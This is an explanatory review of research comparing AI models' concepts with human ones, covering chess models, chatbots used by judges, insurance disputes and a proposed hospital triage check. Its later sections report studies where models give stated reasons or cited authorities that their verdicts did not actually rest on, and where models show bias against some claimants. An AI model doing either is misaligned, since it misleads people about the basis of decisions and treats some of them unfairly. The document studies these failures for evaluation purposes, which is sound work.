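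The concept-trained models also did better on questions about science and facts, but not on questions about everyday common sense. This fits the training, since learning that "put" can replace "placed" doesn't help with working out whether a sticker will hold in the rain. The models were slightly worse at predicting text overall than models trained the ordinary way on the same text, but better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives.

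The same training produced both the closer match with people and the better answers, so these results don't show that one caused the other. Using synonyms for just one word in each passage worked about as well as using them for every eligible word, and a quarter of the passages was enough. Since so little was needed, the training more likely rearranged what the models already knew than taught them much that was new. This change may have been mostly in the final layer, where Zhang and colleagues measured similarity.

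These two 2026 studies show that training can move language and multimodal models somewhat closer to human similarity judgements, sometimes with gains on other measures. Neither tested whether the trained models made better or safer decisions for people. The stronger evidence that human judgements themselves improve performance comes from research on vision models.

### A chess model with fewer human concepts in its deeper layers

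A system might also perform better because its concepts differ from ours. The main example is a grandmaster-level chess model that Lomasov and colleagues studied. It has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and it chooses its moves without searching ahead. Human concepts are easier to detect in its early layers (up to 85% accuracy) than in its deeper ones (50–65%).

Lomasov and colleagues examined layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using chess positions that experts had labelled with one of six concepts, such as the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight. For each concept, they fitted a formula to predict from a layer's activations whether a position contained it. In the deeper layers, the least accurate formulas did no better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. They conclude that training for performance produces "increasingly alien intelligence".

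They also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces so that players can't rely on memorised openings. The rules and strategic ideas stay the same, but the model's play drops towards amateur level. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, and the researchers used them to test the formulas they had fitted to ordinary chess. The paper describes a drop in accuracy of 10–20%, but its detailed results for the most accurate method show a drop of only 4 to 11 percentage points. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and for control of the centre from 77.2% to 72.9%.

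The researchers take this drop as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns, but some of it could come from the formulas, which were also fitted only to ordinary positions. The model's weak play is better evidence of memorisation. It also makes it harder to argue that unfamiliar concepts are superior, because whatever the deeper layers use works very well in ordinary chess but badly in a close variant that a human expert could still play sensibly.

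The claim that stronger play leads away from human concepts is harder to support. The study compares early and late layers of one model, not weaker and stronger players, and the model needs all its layers to choose a move. Late layers, which are closer to outputting the move, may also no longer need information that earlier layers have already used, such as the fact that a knight stands on an outpost. The human concept could therefore fade without a nonhuman one replacing it.

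High accuracy in the early layers also has more than one possible explanation. These layers are close to the description of the board, so a formula might work out who controls the centre from the positions of the pieces, even if the model doesn't use that concept. Lomasov and colleagues measured the layers without altering them, so their results don't show whether human concepts limit how well the model plays. Researchers could test this by training a copy to preserve those concepts in its deeper layers and seeing whether it plays worse.

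AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, is better evidence that a system can do without human instruction. Some of its concepts may still have been human ones. Lisa Schut and colleagues, whose method the chess study adapted, examined how AlphaZero develops concepts that people can interpret.

### When unfamiliar concepts are an advantage

For some problems, human concepts are the wrong standard. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples, where a model should match physical laws rather than people's intuitions. Researchers can also test the results in the laboratory, just as a chess player can check a strange move by seeing who wins. People can use a system whose concepts they don't understand if they can check its results quickly and cheaply and its mistakes do little harm.

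When a model sorts patients by urgency, doctors may not learn for weeks whether a patient should have come first, and they may never learn what would have happened to someone the model sent home if they had stayed. "Urgent" also depends partly on what people consider worth preventing, so no measurement can fully replace human judgement. An unfamiliar grouping of patients could still be useful, for instance if it picked out a pattern of symptoms that doctors had missed, but they would have no good way to tell whether the pattern was real until someone tested it.

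Matching people more closely can also be harmful, because human concepts contain errors and prejudices. E and colleagues note that dimensions learned from human choices can include gender stereotypes. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable. A model trained to group job applicants as recruiters do could learn to reproduce the recruiters' prejudices, and its decisions would look reasonable to people who share those prejudices.

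A model could also use its own concepts for the task and translate the result into human ones. This would keep any advantage the unfamiliar concepts have, but the translation would help people check the decision only if it described what the model based the decision on. One way to test this is to change the case and run the model again. If chest pain is the stated reason for putting a patient first, removing it from the record should usually change the patient's place in the queue.

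## What happens when models judge on people's behalf

Judges in the United States have already asked chatbots what disputed words mean. A difference between a model's concepts and people's can change a ruling, because the ruling may depend on whether a word covers a particular thing, as when the Supreme Court called the tomato a vegetable. American judges often rely on a term's "ordinary meaning", the way ordinary speakers of English would understand it, so researchers can survey the public and compare people's answers with a model's.

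### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, and a child was later injured there. His insurance covered "landscaping", which the policy didn't define. The trial court consulted dictionaries and decided the work wasn't landscaping. When the case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, reached the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom found that the dictionaries didn't settle the matter and had a clerk consult ChatGPT.

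ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered that the installation could count. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but answered that the trampoline counted only under a broad reading of the word and that the choice was a matter of opinion.

The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he didn't build recreational or playground equipment, not because of the chatbots' answers. Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion, which Losey (2024) reprints with comments in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*. Newsom recommends models only as one aid alongside dictionaries, and says judges should try several wordings and several models, and publish both the questions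 and the answers.

Newsom also concluded that it was better to ask the general question of what "landscaping" means. But the two chatbots agreed fairly well on that question and differed on the trampoline, which is what the parties were fighting about. A judge who asks only for a definition still has to apply it to the trampoline. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

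Newsom consulted models mainly because they learn from an enormous range of text, from novels to comment threads, and so should reflect how ordinary people use words. *Speaking of Language* (2026) objects that learning how people use a word is different from being able to describe that use when asked. A model's answer about "landscaping" may reflect dictionaries and online discussions of the word more than the way gardeners and homeowners use it.

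Newsom later consulted models about "physically restrained", in a case about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has restrained them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals used a model to test a claim about common knowledge in an animal-cruelty case. He asked it whether a dog would be harmed if left in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. The paper points out that consulting a model on a word's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it.

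### Comparing models with the public

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) asks whether such methods are reliable and whether they measure what they claim to. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested both points with 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, a driver's satnav is damaged in an accident, and the question is whether it counts as a car "accessory". An earlier study had collected about 30 human answers to each dispute. The researchers put the same disputes to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "Is John covered – yes or no?" and "Do you agree that John is not covered?"

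They then compared the share of people who considered the loss covered with the model's probability for "covered" minus its probability for "not covered". The table gives each model's verdicts on the plain yes-or-no question, then its results on whichever wording matched people best. In 84 of the 138 disputes, a majority of people considered the loss covered.

| Model | "Covered" verdicts | Best R² with people | Human majority predicted |
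|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0.01 | 38% |

Always answering "covered" would match the majority's answer 61% of the time. The last column also overstates how well the models would do on a new case, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cutoff for counting a model's probabilities as "covered", and a judge with a new case would not have those answers.

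Every model was sensitive to wording. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, at least one of the nine wordings produced a different verdict from the others. This figure understates how consistent the better models were, because one different verdict was enough to count and some of the wordings confuse even people ("Do you disagree that John is not covered?"). GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Still, a lawyer who knew which wording produced the verdict they wanted could choose it.

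A mismatch can be hard to interpret. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers "escape of water" from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17% of people did. The prompt told GPT-4 to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bath inside the house is one. People may have been thinking that paint isn't water. If so, GPT-4 may have had ordinary concepts of both "water" and "internal source" but applied only the one it was asked about.

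Most of the 15 models had little training beyond reading text, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that a large amount of text is enough. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) gave similar disputes to GPT-5. With reasoning mode on, its answers depended much less on the wording but still didn't closely match people's. Better models may therefore become reliable before they match the public.

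*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models in law, makes a fair objection to some of the evidence that wording affects models' judgments. Jonathan Choi reworded each of five contract disputes 2,000 times and found that a model's probabilities varied widely. But a court needs to know how often the verdict changes, and a probability can move from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing it. This objection doesn't apply to the insurance study, which counted verdicts.

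A more serious objection is that judges are also imperfect at guessing what the public thinks. Marti and colleagues found that people overestimate how many others share their concepts, and judges may do the same. Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* compared models with judges on real American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78% of the cases, and in 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. The models predicted the consensus about as well as judges who relied on dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation. A model that is wrong in about a fifth of cases may therefore be no worse than current practice, but this is more a reason to use surveys than to trust the model.

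### Agreement on trucks, disagreement on skateboards

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers use models to simulate them. Kruse (2026) gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles of 2,835 people who had taken part in a survey about what counts as a "vehicle". The simulated answers had nearly the same distribution as the real ones, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.915). Kruse also proposes fixing the prompt in advance, so that nobody can reword it until they get the answer they want.

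These results are encouraging, but the survey appeared in 2020, so GPT-4o may have learned the survey's results from its training text, a possibility Kruse discusses. An overall match could also hide errors about borderline items, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits. In an earlier attempt to match surveys about "vehicle", Engel and McAdams tried a series of prompts to find one that worked. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, even their best prompt produced a high correlation with people's answers only for clear cases such as trucks, cars and buses. The correlation was low for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars.

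### What is a reasonable amount of time?

Some legal terms require people to judge value as well as classify things. Anyone can apply a rule such as a speed limit by reading a number, but applying what lawyers call a standard, such as "reasonable care", takes judgement. In earlier research, people's idea of a reasonable amount tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

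Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models for 25 such amounts. The questions included how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removing them from the country, and how many months an employer can stop a former employee from working for a competitor. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times.

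The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and companies more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary. They told the models to answer without reasoning, which may have affected the results. They also removed extreme answers before the comparison. Because people's answers are more spread out, the real difference in variety is probably larger.

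Less variety can be an advantage, since two people with the same case should get the same ruling. But it also spreads mistakes more widely. Twelve answers from one model mostly repeat a single idea of what is reasonable, instead of the twelve that a jury would bring. If courts everywhere used that model, its leaning towards companies would affect every case, and there would be no differing verdicts to reveal it.

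The choice of model can also change the advice people get. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised on whether to break a contract. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking it by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21.0 points, and did not change GPT-5's, which was already at its maximum.

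Both kinds of advice reflect views that people hold. Some people treat a contract as a promise to keep, and others as a choice between doing the work and paying damages. A client who doesn't know which view a model's advice reflects can't tell that another model might have recommended the opposite.

### Similar verdicts from different criteria

A model and people may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Loru and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) tested this with judgements about how reliable news websites are. They compared six models' ratings with those of two organisations that assess news sources, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In another experiment, models and non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking up content from a site, and giving a rating with reasons.

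The models' ratings broadly agreed with the experts', but models and people used different criteria. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on associations between words, and they also found political asymmetries in the ratings. They worry that a model may wrongly treat the way a text is written as evidence that it is reliable.

Suppose one reader distrusts a website because it has published false stories, and another because its headlines are full of capital letters. They will agree about most bad websites but disagree about one that publishes falsehoods in calm, professional prose, which is the kind most likely to deceive people. If a model lists the criteria for its rating, that list is also part of its output, so it doesn't prove what the rating depended on. Removing the capital letters and asking for a new rating would be a better test.

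Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and language models always form judgements differently, even when those judgements agree. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to weighing values, and argue that models differ from people at every stage. For instance, a model that reads a transcript can't detect a threat that a person could hear in the speaker's tone of voice.

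Some of these differences are real, but the paper's strongest claim, that models follow patterns in text without forming any model of the world, is harder to defend. Lepori and colleagues found internal patterns that separate unlikely events from impossible ones, and other researchers have recovered human-like orderings of animals by size. A system trained to predict text can evidently encode some facts about the things the text describes. Whether it uses those facts when making a judgement needs to be tested case by case.

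Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, studied how a model internally represents trust, a concept that matters whenever someone delegates a decision. They derived a list of numbers for "trust" by comparing the internal activity of GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021, on contrasting prompts. They did the same for related concepts from five theories of how people trust one another. To decide what counted as a close match, they first measured the similarities among 60 general emotion concepts.

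The model's concept of trust was closest to a theory by Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which trust rests on beliefs about the other person, such as whether they are able and willing to do what is needed. A theory by Stephen Marsh came second. This shows that the model associates trust with some of the same ideas as researchers do. But the model was compared with theories rather than people's own judgements, and the theories use words that often appear near "trust" in ordinary text. The comparison also doesn't show whom the model would trust, or whether it would use this concept when making decisions.

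### The case for checking first

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, *Nature*, 2026) argues that tests of models' moral judgement should examine the reasons for their verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. It distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Two models might both recommend giving a kidney to the same patient, one because of medical need and the other because similar patients usually came first in its training text. Only the first model is likely to choose well among different patients.

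The paper calls for tests that try to make a model fail as well as tests that confirm what it can do. It adds that moral decisions depend on many details of context and that a system used around the world will encounter people with different moral views. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham argues that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and therefore important evidence that a system is safe to use.

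Existing tests rarely provide such evidence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that most of them check whether a model agrees with people about carefully prepared scenarios. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the tests seldom check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Whoever writes a scenario has already picked out the relevant facts, but in a real case someone has to recognise which details matter, such as a patient's offhand remark about being alone at home.

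A model can't respond to a consideration it doesn't represent, so checking whether it shares human concepts tests one condition for moral competence. Passing wouldn't establish competence, because a model could classify the same cases as harmful that people do and still give harm too little weight.

### Why not just test the outcomes?

A hospital might say it doesn't care how a model groups patients as long as the right ones are seen first. This is a good argument when results are quick and plentiful, as they are for a spam filter.

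Outcome tests are weak on rare cases, however. If one patient in 1,000 has some unusual combination of symptoms, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no such patient. If the sample includes one and the model gets that case wrong, the model's measured accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. For a new disease, there are no past outcomes to test against. But a hospital can write descriptions of rare or new cases and ask people to judge them before any real patient arrives.

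An outcome test also detects only the differences it is designed to measure. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) reports a test of six models on 1,388 vehicle claims. The 133,248 evaluations varied the claimant's gender and whether the model saw the claimant's name and account of events. No model treated men and women significantly differently when it had all the information, as in a conventional audit, but three models, including GPT-5, did when some of it was missing. Most of the bias affected claimants who were non-binary or whose gender wasn't given. These findings came from a broader outcome test, so the lesson is partly to design such tests better.

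In some settings, people are owed reasons as well as a decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of GPT-5.4 on human rights cases, argues that sound legal reasoning matters more than predicting the court's decision, because a court's legitimacy comes from its reasoning. But a model's stated reasons aren't enough to show what its verdict depends on. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that models named legal authorities more often than their verdicts depended on them. The verdicts of a model trained specifically for legal reasoning depended on these authorities no more than those of the general-purpose models taken together.

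These studies measure agreement, consistency or bias, but they don't track how a model's results on a concept test relate to its later mistakes, which weakens the case for concept checks. Until a study does, it makes sense to use concept checks alongside outcome tests rather than in place of them.

### Biased and disputed concepts

Another objection is that human concepts contain prejudice, so a model could pass the check and still treat people unfairly, for example by sorting job applicants as biased recruiters do. But a check can also expose the prejudice if it includes judgements from the people it harms. Patel and colleagues could see whose answers the models resembled only because they had recorded the participants' age, sex, race and education. Whether a shared concept is fair is a separate question, which may already be settled in law.

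People also disagree about the concepts that matter most, so there may be no single human answer for a model to match. Marti and colleagues found that even the concept of a penguin comes in several versions, and scholars argue that men and women, or Black and white Americans, may judge some conduct differently. According to the Volokh Conspiracy post, even a survey doesn't settle a word's ordinary meaning.

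Comparing models with people is still useful when people disagree, but disagreement changes what a model should do. If 95% of people call something urgent, a model that calls it routine doesn't share their judgment. If people split evenly, the model should report the split or pass the case to a person. By this standard, Bard's answer that the trampoline was a matter of opinion may have been better than ChatGPT's yes. In the insurance study, people could answer "can't decide" but models had to choose yes or no, so models couldn't get credit for recognising a close case.

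### A check that an organisation could run

A hospital that wants a model to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine" should start by listing the concepts that the decision depends on. A concept belongs on the list if the decision about a message could change when the concept no longer applied. "Urgent" is on the list, and "getting worse" and "alone at home" may be too. For this task, it doesn't matter whether the model shares human concepts that don't affect the decision, such as "banjo".

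Next, the hospital should collect judgements from the people who will use the decisions and the people affected by them, here nurses, doctors and patients. It should keep each person's answers, because an average could hide a disagreement between nurses and patients about what can wait.

The model and the people should then do at least two tasks with the same cases. They could label each patient's message urgent or routine, and separately choose which of two patients should be seen first. A model that labels one patient's message urgent and another's routine, then puts the routine one first, isn't applying a stable concept. The hospital should also vary the wording and the order of the options to see how much the model's answers change, and then settle on the prompt it will use.

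The results mean little without knowing how often people agree with one another. They also need splitting into clear and borderline cases, as an invented example with 200 messages shows:

| Messages | Two nurses agree | The model and a nurse agree |
|---|---|---|
| 160 clear cases | 95% | 95% |
| 40 borderline cases | 70% | 50% |
| All 200 | 90% | 86% |

The model seems almost as good as another nurse overall, but on the borderline messages it agrees with a nurse only 50% of the time, no more often than a coin toss would. Forty messages are too few to be sure, because the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the hospital should write more. Pairs of messages that differ in one detail are especially useful. If adding "and I live alone" changes the nurses' answers but not the model's, the hospital has found a consideration that the model doesn't detect or doesn't use.

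Finally, the hospital should find out which mismatches lead to bad decisions. It can run the model alongside the nurses without using its judgments in patient care, then follow up the patients on whom the model and the nurses disagree. If patients whom the model classified as routine later need emergency care, the mismatch is dangerous. If the model is right more often than the nurses, its unfamiliar grouping may be worth learning from, a possibility the chess study also raised. The hospital should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

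Researchers already use most of these steps in published studies, where they survey the public, repeat questions in different wordings, compare tasks and estimate how much people agree. They less often choose concepts by working back from a decision or ask the people affected, and they have done the least work on linking mismatches to later errors. The full sequence is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents bad decisions.

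We found no 2026 system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), technical standard or law that requires such a check, but one may exist, because we drew on studies of models rather than a survey of regulation. An organisation that wants the check should therefore ask for it when buying a system rather than assume that the developer has done it.
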